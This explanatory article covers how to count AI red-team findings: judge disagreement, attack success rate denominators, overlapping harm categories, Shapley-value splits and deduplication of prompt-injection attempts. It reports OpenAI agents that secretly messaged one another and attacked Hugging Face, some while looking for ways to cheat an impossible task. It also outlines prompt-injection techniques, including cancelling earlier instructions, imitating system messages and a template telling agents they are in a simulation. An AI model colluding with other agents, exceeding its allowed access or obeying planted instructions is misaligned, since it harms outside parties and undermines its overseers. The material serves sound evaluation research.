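# Counting AI red-team findings when attacks, categories and test windows overlap

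## What counts as a hit and where overlap comes from

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) traces it from military war-gaming, where a red team played the enemy to test a plan, to computer security. With AI systems, it usually means trying to get a model to do something its developer has ruled out, such as helping with fraud or writing malware. Testers log what works, but it is hard to tell from the log how many failures there were or how often they occurred. Testers reword prompts that have already worked and file one response under two policies, so a single weakness can appear many times.

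A case from July 2026 could be counted as one failure or about 700, depending on whether one counts incidents or agents. OpenAI ran a hacking test on tens of thousands of AI agents, which are language models that act on a computer autonomously. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and many of these went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that only one or two agents were previously believed to be responsible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) put the number at about 700 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group.)

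Other figures from the same investigation have the same problem. The agents' shared message board held about 1.2 million entries, but more than a million were fragments of fewer than 6,000 files. After the investigators reassembled the fragments, they had roughly 70,000 messages and files. The figure of 700 also depends on what was included. A language model read about 1,300 transcripts and marked those in which an agent attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped the attack. Counting only the attacks themselves would have given the same number or a smaller one.

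### From an attempt to a failure

An *attempt* is one prompt or conversation meant to make the system misbehave, together with the response. Each attempt has a *goal*, the harmful outcome that the tester wants, and many attempts can share one goal. A *judge*, which can be a person, a simple program or another model, decides whether the response meets a *criterion*, the stated condition for counting it as a failure of a given kind. An attempt that the judge marks as successful is a *hit*. A *finding* is a reported failure based on one or more hits. The *underlying failure* is the weakness that caused it and that one repair would remove. Suppose a tester asks a shop's chatbot for another customer's address in ten different wordings and gets it four times. That makes ten attempts at one goal, with four hits, which the tester may well report as one finding. The underlying failure might be a missing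 check on who is asking.

Dangerous-capability evaluations follow the same chain but have a different aim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as tests of whether a model has particularly dangerous knowledge or skills, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks. An attempt at a task takes the place of the attack, and a solved task counts as the hit.

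The number of hits depends heavily on which judge scores the responses. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm, while only five developed their own. They then gave the same 1,040 responses to eight judges drawn from those papers. The judges counted between 1.9% and 7.7% of the responses as hits. All eight agreed on 928 responses, rejecting nearly all of them as hits, so the whole spread came from the other 112. Moving the cutoff on one judge's five-point scale lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. The responses came from two old open models, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the spread is due to the judges because all eight scored the same text.

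Differences between judges can be far larger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases. A language model counted 4 when it also scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

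A judge's errors feed into the rate in a predictable way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected observed rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate of success, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly marks. Take a true rate of 2% and a judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The expected observed rate is 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%, and almost three quarters of the hits are mistakes. Removing duplicates from such a record would leave most of the error in place.

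The usual summary of a test is the *attack success rate*, which can mean either hits divided by attempts or goals reached divided by goals tried. A rate is therefore nearly useless for comparison unless its denominator is stated. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name suggests the first meaning, but published rates generally use the second.

### Some statistics, with small numbers

A probability of 10% per attempt means that about one in ten attempts succeeds over a long series. Two attempts are *independent* if the result of one gives no information about the result of the other. In that case the probabilities multiply, and the chance that both succeed is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But if the second prompt is a light rewording of the first and always gets the same result, the chance that both succeed is 10%, and the second attempt gives the tester no new information.

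Many attempts in red-team records are not independent. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on the memory of AI agents, builds its cases from shared families of meaning, so it does not treat single queries as independent samples. The Hugging Face agents were not independent either, because they were reading one another's messages. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board once the attack was under way quickly joined in.

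The *standard error* measures how much an observed rate typically differs from the true rate by chance. For n independent attempts with success rate p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Ten hits in 100 attempts give √(0.1 × 0.9/100) = 0.03, or three percentage points. A 95% *confidence interval* extends about two standard errors on either side of the observed rate, which in this example is roughly 4% to 16%. If a tester repeated the whole test many times and calculated a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Executive Gov reported that draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, asks evaluators to publish either a standard error or a confidence interval with their scores.

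The formula takes every attempt to be fresh evidence, and overlap breaks that assumption. If the 100 attempts were really ten prompts with ten copies each, and the copies always agreed, the tester would have ten trials. The standard error would be 9.5 points instead of three. (Statisticians would say that the effective sample size is ten.)

A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if a starting assumption is true. Suppose a developer says that attempts of a certain kind now succeed only 5% of the time, and a tester gets four hits in 20 independent attempts. If the developer is right, about 1.6% of such tests would produce four or more hits, so the p-value is 0.016. This result casts doubt on the developer's figure, but it is a common mistake to read the p-value as a 1.6% chance that the figure is true.

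### Four sources of overlap

One response can meet several criteria. A message that impersonates a bank and asks for a customer's account details breaks a rule on fraud and probably one on privacy. If each policy team keeps its own tally, adding the tallies counts the message twice. Evaluators can count the message fully in each category or split the count between them, as long as they say which method they used.

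Several prompts can also exploit the same weakness. When testers find a wording that works, they try variations on it, and attack programs generate thousands of them. Prompts made from one template, or by paraphrasing one another, form a *prompt family*, and their results tend to be similar. This overlap is harder to see than a double tag, because two prompts may look quite different and still succeed for the same reason. To merge such findings, evaluators need a rule for deciding when two findings are the same failure, and often they need to diagnose the system as well.

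Overlap also comes from repeated attempts at one goal. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to a model 100 times without changing a word. That produced 5,000 responses, but the study reports results over the 50 requests, counting each request once however many of its 100 responses pass. Counting by response and counting by request are both legitimate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations go wrong, treats single-attempt and multi-attempt rates as estimates of different quantities. It adds that successes build up at different speeds for near-duplicate attempts and freshly sampled ones.

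Finally, several windows can contain the same hit. A *window* is a stretch of time, of a log or of the space of prompts over which somebody counts hits. If a monitor counts hits over a full hour and starts a new count every ten minutes, a single hit at 10:50 falls into six of those hours, the ones that begin at 10:00, 10:10 and so on up to 10:50. Adding up the six counts would give six hits instead of one. Collections of records can overlap too. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts and later a second set of 1,196. The sum is about 1,480, but the investigators reviewed only about 1,300 different transcripts, because some were in both sets.

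When these sources occur together, the inflation multiplies. If ten prompts exploit one weakness, and each hit has two policy tags and falls in three test windows, that weakness can appear in a careless total as 60 events.

### The example test

In a hypothetical test, testers write 200 prompts, ten from each of 20 templates, and send each prompt once. The judge marks 24 hits. Template A accounts for ten of them, template B for eight, and six other templates for one each. The remaining 12 templates never succeed. Engineers find that A and B exploit the same weakness, while the six single hits each have a different cause.

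The policy's three categories are fraud, privacy and malware. Ten hits are marked as fraud only, 12 as fraud and privacy, and two as all three. That makes 10 × 1 + 12 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 40 category marks, of which 24 are for fraud, 14 for privacy and 2 for malware.

| Count | What it counts | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | category marks | How many reviews will there be if each policy team reads every hit in its category? |
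| 24 | hits, out of 200 attempts | How often does a prompt from this set succeed? |
| 8 | templates with at least one hit, out of 20 | How many of these ways of asking can get through? |
| 7 | underlying failures | How many repairs does the developer need to make? |

All four counts are correct, but using one in place of another causes mistakes. Dividing 40 by 200 gives 20%, which can be mistaken for the attack success rate. Only 24 attempts succeeded, so the actual rate is 12%. Adding the category rates of 12% for fraud, 7% for privacy and 1% for malware also gives 20%, and is the same error, because every privacy hit and every malware hit is already among the fraud hits.

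The 12% figure also has a weakness: it depends on how many prompts the testers happened to write from each template. If they had written 50 from template A instead of ten, and all 50 had worked, they would have recorded 64 hits in 240 attempts, or 27%, even though the system and the count of seven underlying failures would be the same. The 200 attempts also don't behave like independent trials with a common success rate of 12%. If they did, template A would succeed ten times out of ten in only about one in 1.6 billion tests.

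The count of seven also doesn't show a developer how much each fix would help. Fixing the cause that A and B share would remove 18 of the 24 hits and lower the rate on this set of prompts to 3%. Fixing any one of the other causes would remove only one hit.

### What the count is for

People use counts from red-teaming to draw up a list of repairs, to estimate a rate, or to decide whether a system has crossed a threshold. A repair list should count underlying failures, so duplicates are mostly unnecessary, though they help in deciding what to fix first. A rate needs every attempt, including failures, and a clear definition of the population of attempts it describes. Removing duplicate hits while keeping all the unsuccessful attempts would artificially lower the rate. A threshold, as Bengio and colleagues define it, is a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk and triggers some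 action, such as tighter security before release. Whether repeated hits matter for a threshold depends on how the limit is worded. One sound success is enough to show that "the model can do this at all", but showing that "the model does this in more than 5% of attempts" requires a rate with a realistic margin of error.

In the Hugging Face case, the right count depends on what it is used for. The number of things to repair is much closer to one than to 700. The agents shared a channel that should not have existed, and many of them looked for ways to cheat because their task was accidentally impossible. Those are two things to fix, perhaps along with a few others. The rate depends on the denominator, since 700 is about 58% of the agents that used the message board but at most a few percent of all the agents that OpenAI launched. If the limit is that no agent may attack an outside company,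 one agent was enough to cross it.

Still, the 700 should not be recorded only as one. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so the number taking part was part of the danger. A tester who merges duplicates should keep the original count next to the merged one.

A single hit can settle whether a failure exists. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof", with no attempt at measurement. It works well for this purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack programs consistently get harmful behaviour out of frontier systems. But the proof depends on judging the hit correctly. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, one automated judge flagged 34 responses from one model that the human annotator did not count,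 and 32 of them were refusals, so a person should read a lone hit before anyone relies on it.

A single hit shows that a template can work, but it is very weak evidence of how often it does. In the example test, each of the six minor templates produced one hit in ten attempts. Even if those ten attempts were independent, an exact 95% confidence interval for the template's success rate would run from about 0.3% to 45%.

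## One failure that meets several criteria

In the example test, 14 of the 24 hits break more than one rule. How evaluators count those 14 heavily affects the figures a developer reports for each category.

### Where the extra labels come from

Some categories overlap because they describe different aspects of the same act. For example, a fake bank message can break the rules on both fraud and privacy.

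Other categories overlap because one contains another. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of software weaknesses that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, has more than 900 entries on four levels, from broad groups to specific variants. One flaw can match several entries, as Mo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *REDCODER*. Entry 78 covers code that lets a user's input run as an operating-system command, and entry 88 covers code that lets the input add options to a command. Both belong under entry 77, the general entry for command injection.

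Mo and colleagues built a program that talks to a coding model for up to five turns and tries to get insecure code out of it. A scanner, Amazon CodeGuru, then checks the code for CWE weaknesses. When a PhD student checked 20 of these conversations by hand, the student and the scanner agreed in 18 cases on whether the code was vulnerable. They agreed much less on which CWE labels applied. The scanner assigned CWE-77, CWE-78 and CWE-88 together to four conversations, and the student did not find all three in any of them. Of the ten conversations that both marked as vulnerable, only one got the same set of labels from both. The sample is small and the coding models are old, but the results suggest that a count of vulnerable conversations is more reliable than a count by type of weakness.

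Labels also multiply when software maps each finding to several security frameworks. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), of the security company Dreadnode, describe such a system in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. In a test of Meta's model Llama Scout, it used five tags: one each from OWASP, NIST and Google, and two from MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. If all 573 findings carried all five tags, there would be 2,865 framework entries. The system chooses the tags based on the attacker's goal and the type of attack, so the model's response doesn't affect them. The tags help an auditor who works with one framework, but having five instead of one doesn't add to the evidence of a failure.

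Attacks can have several labels too. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a message, email or web page to make a model follow the attacker's instructions. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, which they present in *SoK*, sorts such text into six classes according to how it works:

- it manipulates the instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier ones
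- it imitates a trusted source, such as a system message
- it disguises the wording
- it gives the model a reason to comply
- it sets up a false role or situation
- it dictates the form of the answer.

The six classes divide further into 34 techniques. Damianakis and Psounis used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 8,663 attack texts, made up of 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks and a random sample of 4,000 from a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. The model assigned every label that applied and quoted the words that justified it. Two runs on a sample of 64 texts gave nearly the same classes, scoring 0.99 where 1 is a perfect match, but a model can repeat its own mistakes. Better evidence comes from 300 texts that one of the researchers labelled without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels matched at 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. Nobody measured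 whether a second person would have agreed.

The median benchmark template combined two classes and three techniques. About 38% had a single class, 77% had one or two, and none had more than five. The instruction manipulation class appeared in 99.2% of the templates, partly because the labelling rules put a text there if it fits nowhere else. The label therefore provides very little information about any particular attack.

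The shares of the six classes add up to about 191% for the benchmarks, or 1.9 classes per template, and about 327% for the competition sample, or 3.3 classes per attack. The same number of attacks would therefore produce about 70% more class labels in the competition than in the benchmarks, because the competition's attackers combined more methods. These labels also describe what attackers tried, and only about 1.4% of the distinct submissions to that competition achieved their objective.

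### Four ways to count

The example test has 10 hits for fraud only, 12 for fraud and privacy, and 2 for fraud, privacy and malware. Evaluators can count them in four ways.

| Rule | Fraud | Privacy | Malware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit in every category | 24 | 14 | 2 | 40 |
| Equal split | 16.67 | 6.67 | 0.67 | 24 |
| Most severe label only | 10 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Union | – | – | – | 24 |

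*Full credit* counts a hit in every category it belongs to. The fraud count of 24 means that 24 responses broke the fraud rule, and it stays at 24 however the developer defines the other categories. This is usually the best rule for a team responsible for one policy. It causes trouble only when somebody adds the category counts together and treats the total of 40 as the number of distinct responses.

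An *equal split* divides each hit equally among its labels. Fraud gets 10 + 12/2 + 2/3 = 16.67, privacy gets 12/2 + 2/3 = 6.67, and malware gets 2/3. The total is again 24, which is useful for charting shares or dividing a repair budget. But 16.67 is not a number of events, and it depends on which other categories exist. Suppose the developer adds a deception category and all 24 hits fall into it. Fraud then drops to 9.5, although the model has not changed.

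Nested labels make this worse. In one of the conversations that Mo and colleagues checked, the scanner reported three nested CWE entries for command injection (77, 78 and 88) and entry 22, which covers code that lets a user reach files outside the intended folder. An equal split would assign three quarters of that conversation to command injection and a quarter to the file problem, only because the CWE has more entries for command injection. Evaluators can avoid this by merging nested labels before splitting the count, which would assign half to each problem.

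Under the *most severe label* rule, each hit counts once, in its most serious category. If malware ranks above privacy and privacy above fraud, the counts are 2 for malware, 12 for privacy and 10 for fraud. These are whole numbers that add up to 24, and the worst failures keep their full weight. But less serious categories look rarer than they are, since all 24 responses broke the fraud rule and the table counts only 10 of them under fraud. The counts also depend heavily on the ranking. If fraud ranked above privacy, they would be 2 for malware, 22 for fraud and none for privacy, because every privacy hit is also a fraud hit.

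This rule can also be misleading about progress. If a repair removes the malware from the two worst responses but leaves the fraud and the privacy violation, the privacy count rises from 12 to 14, although nothing has got worse.

The *union* counts each hit once, however many categories it falls into. It is the right numerator for the overall attack success rate of 12%, but it doesn't show which kinds of harm occurred, so most reports also need full credit by category.

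Evaluators can add category totals if every hit has exactly one label, or if they have split the hits or assigned each to a single category. They can also add full-credit totals if they want a number of labels. Otherwise they must correct for the overlaps. In the example test, 14 hits are in both fraud and privacy, two in both fraud and malware, two in both privacy and malware, and two in all three. The union is therefore

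24 + 14 + 2 − (14 + 2 + 2) + 2 = 24.

The last 2 is added back because the subtraction removes the hits with all three labels once too often. This calculation requires the overlaps, which published results often leave out. A reader who knows only the category totals of 24, 14 and 2 can tell that the number of hits is between 24 (the largest category) and 40 (the sum).

### Why an equal split is the Shapley value

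Dividing a hit equally follows from the *Shapley value*, a standard method in game theory for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Each member's share is the amount it adds when it joins the group, averaged over all possible orders in which the members could join one at a time.

Here the members are the labels, and the value of a set of labels is the number of findings that carry at least one of them. If each hit in the example test is a finding, fraud alone has a value of 24, privacy alone 14 and malware alone 2. Privacy and malware together have a value of 14, and any set that includes fraud has a value of 24. The three labels can be ordered in six ways.

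| Order of joining | Fraud adds | Privacy adds | Malware adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| fraud, privacy, malware | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| fraud, malware, privacy | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| privacy, fraud, malware | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| privacy, malware, fraud | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| malware, fraud, privacy | 22 | 0 | 2 |
| malware, privacy, fraud | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Average | 16.67 | 6.67 | 0.67 |

The averages always match the equal split exactly. If a finding has k labels, the first of them to join adds the finding, and the others add nothing for it. Over all the orders, each of the k labels comes first equally often, so each gets 1/k of the finding. Adding up the findings gives the equal split. *MaxShapley* (2025) contains a more general version of this result, in which players cover regions of a space and share each region equally with the others who cover it.

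Karpov (2014) used the same reasoning in *Equal weights coauthorship sharing and the Shapley value are equivalent* to justify dividing the credit for a paper equally among its authors. The Shapley rule likewise divides the price of a joint museum pass equally among the museums that its holder visited (*Order preservation with dummies in the musseum pass problem*, 2023).

The Shapley value is also the only rule that meets the four conditions set out in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025). The shares must add up to the worth of the whole group. Members who contribute the same must get equal shares. A member who never adds anything must get nothing. And if two games are combined, each member's share must be the sum of its shares in the two. Full credit fails the first condition, since its shares add up to 40. The most-severe rule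 fails the second, because two labels that appear on exactly the same findings can get very different counts.

The split would be the same if the game credited a set of labels only with findings whose labels all lie in the set, which would be just as reasonable. Under that rule, fraud alone would be worth 10, and privacy alone and malware alone would be worth nothing. Game theorists call this second game the dual of the first. A game and its dual always have the same Shapley value, a property that *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games* (2025) uses in a proof.

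The argument supports the equal split only for dividing a number of findings among labels that deserve equal treatment. It assumes that every finding counts as one, however much harm it could do.

### Keeping severity separate

That assumption leads to the most serious objection to splitting. The two malware hits are probably the worst in the example test, since each breaks all three rules. Yet each adds only a third of a hit to any category, while a response that breaks only the fraud rule adds a whole one. If the developer allowed at most one malware failure before release, the model would pass with a split count of 0.67, even though the test found two malware failures.

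The usual reply is that a count shouldn't have to express severity. Evaluators can record severity in a separate field, where each hit counts as one. If they rate malware as critical, privacy violations as high and fraud alone as medium, the test has two critical hits, 12 high and ten medium. The most-severe rule gives the same numbers, but a separate field leaves the category counts unchanged, so the developer can still see that 24 responses involved fraud. A limit on malware should use the full-credit count of two.

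This reply is convincing as long as readers see both fields. It also works better if severity depends on what the response contains, since one leaked phone number is less serious than a thousand. Dheekonda and colleagues keep severity apart from the framework tags, but their system calculates it from a score for how far the model complied and from the category of the attacker's goal, so severity still includes a judgement about categories. For example, a phishing email and a job advert with gendered language both got the full compliance score of 1.0, but the email was rated critical and the advert only high.

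A headline rate can also hide how severe the findings are. The Llama Scout test had a reported attack success rate of 85%, which matches 573 findings from 674 attacks. But the same results list only 401 attacks as full jailbreaks (cases where the model did what it should have refused) and 20 as partial ones, or 62% of attacks in total. The other 253 were refusals. There are 152 more findings than full or partial jailbreaks, and 152 findings have low severity, so the 85% appears to include 152 refusals.

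### Meeting any criterion or all of them

Evaluators also have to decide whether a response that meets only some of the criteria is a hit. In the example test, a response is a hit if it meets *any* of the three criteria, which gives 24 hits in 200 responses, a rate of 12%. If a response had to meet *all* three, there would be two hits, a rate of 1%.

The choice between "any" and "all" should depend on how the criteria relate to one another. Fraud, privacy violations and malware are separate harms, and each is bad enough alone, so a response should count as a failure if it meets any of the three criteria. Requiring all three would exclude 12 responses that broke both the fraud and the privacy rules. But sometimes the criteria are parts of one harm. Instructions for making a weapon may count as a failure only if they address the request, are specific enough to follow and would actually work.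 "All" is the better rule in that case, because an answer that is on topic but useless does no damage.

Adding a criterion can raise an "any" rate but not lower it, and can lower an "all" rate but not raise it. Two developers with checklists of different lengths can therefore get different rates from identical models. Evaluators face the same choice between "any" and "all" when they combine the results of whole evaluations.

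Mo and colleagues use an "any" rule, which counts a conversation as a success if the scanner finds any CWE weakness in any of the model's responses. They argue that requiring a particular CWE entry would miss real vulnerabilities. Their hand check supports this, since the student and the scanner rarely chose the same labels. But an attack aimed at one weakness also counts as a success if it produces a different one, so the rate doesn't measure how well the attacker can get a chosen flaw.

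A judge's mistakes also affect the "any" and "all" rules differently. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless responses on each of three criteria. If the mistakes are independent, "any" will flag 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% of harmless responses, and "all" will flag 0.02³, or one in 125,000. But if the judge makes all three mistakes on the same responses, perhaps because it counts a refusal as an answer when the refusal repeats the request, both rules will flag 2%, and requiring all three criteria will prevent no more false positives than using one.

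This is a reason for caution about the two malware hits. If one judge applied all three criteria, a single misreading could have produced all three labels, so together they may not confirm that something went badly wrong. Such duplicate labels also multiply false alarms when evaluators run a separate statistical test on each category.

### When several judges agree

The choice of judge can matter more than the counting rule. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) show this in *When Scanners Lie*, a study of Garak, an open-source scanner that sends known attacks to a model and scores the responses. Garak's own judges are mostly rules that match certain phrases or patterns. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack on three models and had the same responses scored again by a language model, Grok 4.1, with general instructions on what counts as a successful attack.

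The judges disagreed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them. Disagreement was highest in the Misleading category, at 97%. Erez and colleagues estimate that the choice of judge can shift a reported success rate by up to 33% in either direction.

A third model, GPT-5.2, scored the responses in the 22 unstable categories to test which judge was better. It agreed with Garak's judges 72% of the time and with Grok 89%. GPT-5.2 also agreed with a human on 93% of a sample of 200 responses, which makes it a reasonable guide, though only one person did the labelling. Without that check, its agreement with Grok would be weak evidence, because two language models may make the same mistakes. Garak's simple rules did better than Grok in four categories, so replacing them everywhere would be a mistake.

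If a phrase-matching rule scores one category and a language model scores another, the difference between the two categories' rates may come from the judges. Evaluators should check a sample from each category by hand before they conclude that a system is weaker against one kind of attack than another.

Taking a majority vote among several judges, another obvious precaution, didn't help in the Garak study. The majority verdict of three language models matched GPT-5.2's on 88.1% of responses, while Grok's alone matched on 89.3%. Voting is less useful when judges make the same mistakes, as language models often do.

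The usual measure is the panel's effective sample size, here the number of independent judges it is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and all k judges count; if they always coincide, ρ is 1 and the panel is worth one judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

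Newer and better models don't solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. On a general test, the three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the panel worth about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from three different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independence. On a set of 300 safety comparisons, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below the models' individual average of 71%.

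Using different kinds of judges can help. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective sample size on the general test rose from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups tended to fail on different items. The vote's accuracy rose only slightly, from 90% to 91.5%, and the three leading models from different companies still did better without the others, at 93.3%. Hossain and colleagues recommend first comparing judges with a small set of trusted answers to find which mistakes they share. For a red-team record, this means having people label some of the responses, including some on which all the judges agree.

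## Deciding when two findings are the same failure

The count of seven underlying failures in the example test relies on the engineers' diagnosis. Most testers don't have a diagnosis when they start counting, so they often merge findings by a simpler rule. The common rules range roughly from strict ones, which merge few findings, to loose ones, which merge many.

| Merge two findings if they share | What the analyst needs | What the result lists | Typical error |
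|---|---|---|---|
| the same text | the prompts | distinct texts | counts every rewording as new |
| nearly the same text | a numerical measure of similarity | groups of similar prompts | groups prompts by topic instead of method |
| a strategy | a description of how each attack works | methods of attack | merges different weaknesses that one method exploits |
| a cause | a diagnosis of the system | weaknesses | mistakes a symptom for the cause |
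| a repair | test results before and after a fix | repairs | merges unrelated failures that a blunt fix happens to stop |

The order is only rough. For example, one prompt can succeed against two models for different reasons. Exact matching would count those two hits as one failure, while diagnosing their causes would count them as two.

### Identical and similar texts

A program can find exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each text, called a hash, and merging the texts whose hashes match. This is fast and requires no judgement, but changing a single comma changes the hash, so the method misses reworded copies.

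Merging only exact matches can still halve a total. In LLMail-Inject, a competition run mainly by Microsoft researchers, participants wrote emails to trick an AI email assistant into sending an unauthorised message. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports 461,640 submissions from 839 participants but only 208,095 distinct prompts, so each distinct prompt appears 2.2 times on average.

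The competition had 64 levels, each with its own combination of model, defence and method of retrieving emails, and a team could try one email on several levels. Teams could also resubmit an unchanged email, which might succeed on a later try because the models' answers varied. A developer comparing defences needs the repeats, since each level is a separate test, but a researcher counting how many different emails people wrote should remove them.

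Analysts usually merge similar but not identical texts by using *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list defines a direction in space. The *cosine similarity* of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The analyst picks a cutoff, such as 0.8, and links every pair above it. Each group, called a *connected component*, consists of all the texts that the links connect, directly or through other texts.

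These groups can contain texts that are not alike. Suppose the vectors for prompts A, B and C point at 0°, 35° and 70°. A and B have a similarity of cos 35° = 0.82, as do B and C. Both pairs pass the cutoff, so all three prompts end up in one group, even though the similarity of A and C is only cos 70° = 0.34. This effect is called *chaining*, and it tends to get worse as a collection grows, because there are more in-between texts to link the others.

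Analysts can prevent chaining by requiring every pair in a group to pass the cutoff. If prompts A and C each match B but not each other, B can then join A or C but not both, and the choice is arbitrary. Analysts can also compare each prompt with one typical example, but then the result depends on which example they choose. All three prompts merge if the example is B, but C stays out if it is A. Whichever method they use, they should check the least similar pair in each group, because a group with high average similarity can still contain a bad match.

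A single cutoff is also crude, because people can reword some sentences more freely than others. In the second phase of LLMail-Inject, the organisers blocked emails that were too close to successful ones from the first phase, and they gave each known attack sentence its own cutoff. They had a language model paraphrase the sentence, measured how far each paraphrase was from the original, and counted any new sentence within the largest of those distances as a copy. This is better than using one cutoff for everything, but it is only reliable for the kind of rewording that the language model produces, so a person who rewords an attack differently may get past it.

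The number of groups depends heavily on the method. Abdelnabi and colleagues grouped their 208,095 prompts with two methods, using word frequencies instead of an embedding model. The first, k-means, puts every text in a group and normally requires the analyst to choose the number of groups in advance. It produced 500 groups. The second, HDBSCAN, can leave out a text that is too unlike the others. It produced 198 groups and left out 92,615 prompts, or 45% of the total. If each leftover prompt is its own kind of attack, the participants found nearly 93,000 kinds rather than 198.

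### A competition with several totals

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a broader test of prompt injection. The company Gray Swan AI ran it with several AI developers and the British and US government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios by planting text in emails, code files and web pages. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user in its final answer.

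Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. After the organisers removed exact duplicates, there were 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use attempts, which counts the 203,954 unsubmitted attempts as failures, although some of them might have been judged successful. The rate per submission can overstate success because participants could leave out attacks that had clearly failed.

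The organisers removed duplicates only when somebody had used the same text against the same model in the same scenario. If a participant sent one text to ten models in 20 scenarios, all 200 attempts stayed in the data. That is reasonable for comparing models, which requires a separate result for each, but it means 8,648 is not the number of different attacks, or even of different texts.

Counting scenarios instead of attempts makes the strongest model look much weaker. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, the lowest rate in the competition, but at least one attack worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) in the results, which exclude four scenarios from a trial round. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 8.5%, and failed at least once in all 37. Both models are now out of date.

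To find attacks that worked widely with only small changes, Dziemian and colleagues linked successful attacks whose cosine similarity was above 0.8, treated each connected component as a group, and kept only groups that covered at least three scenarios. This left five groups, with 63, 19, 18, 11 and 6 attacks. The largest group covered 21 scenarios and nine models. All 63 attacks in it used the same template, which tells the agent that it is inside a simulation and presents the attacker's instructions as the controls.

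Chaining probably had little effect on this group, since its average similarity was 0.92. The groups of 18 and 11 are more doubtful because their averages were about 0.83, so close to the cutoff that some pairs may well fall below it.

The five groups contain 117 attacks in total. It isn't clear from the paper whether the researchers searched all 8,648 successes or a sample of 2,679 selected for a benchmark, so the groups make up either 1.4% or 4.4% of the attacks searched. The paper also gives no figures for groups that covered only one or two scenarios, so readers can't subtract the repeats to work out how many distinct attacks there were.

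A few people produced most of the data, with the 50 most active participants accounting for about 88% of the activity. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, and three of the other groups also had a single author. Only the group of 19 had more than one, with nine contributors. If the participant who wrote the 63 attacks had stopped after one success in each scenario, the group would have had 21 members, but the models would have been just as vulnerable.

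Dziemian and colleagues also sorted the attacks by strategy. They used a language model to describe the strategies in each submission, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. They grouped these by similarity into nearly 1,000 clusters, had language models summarise and shorten the list, and edited it by hand. The final list had 27 strategies, such as forging an error message or claiming to be an administrator. When they applied the list to all the attempts, they found an average of four strategies per attempt.

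Each attempt has four strategy labels, so the strategies can't serve directly as groups. Merging any two attacks that share a strategy would link attacks into long chains and might put nearly everything in one group. If attacks had to share all their strategies, the same basic trick would count as new whenever somebody added an appeal to urgency.

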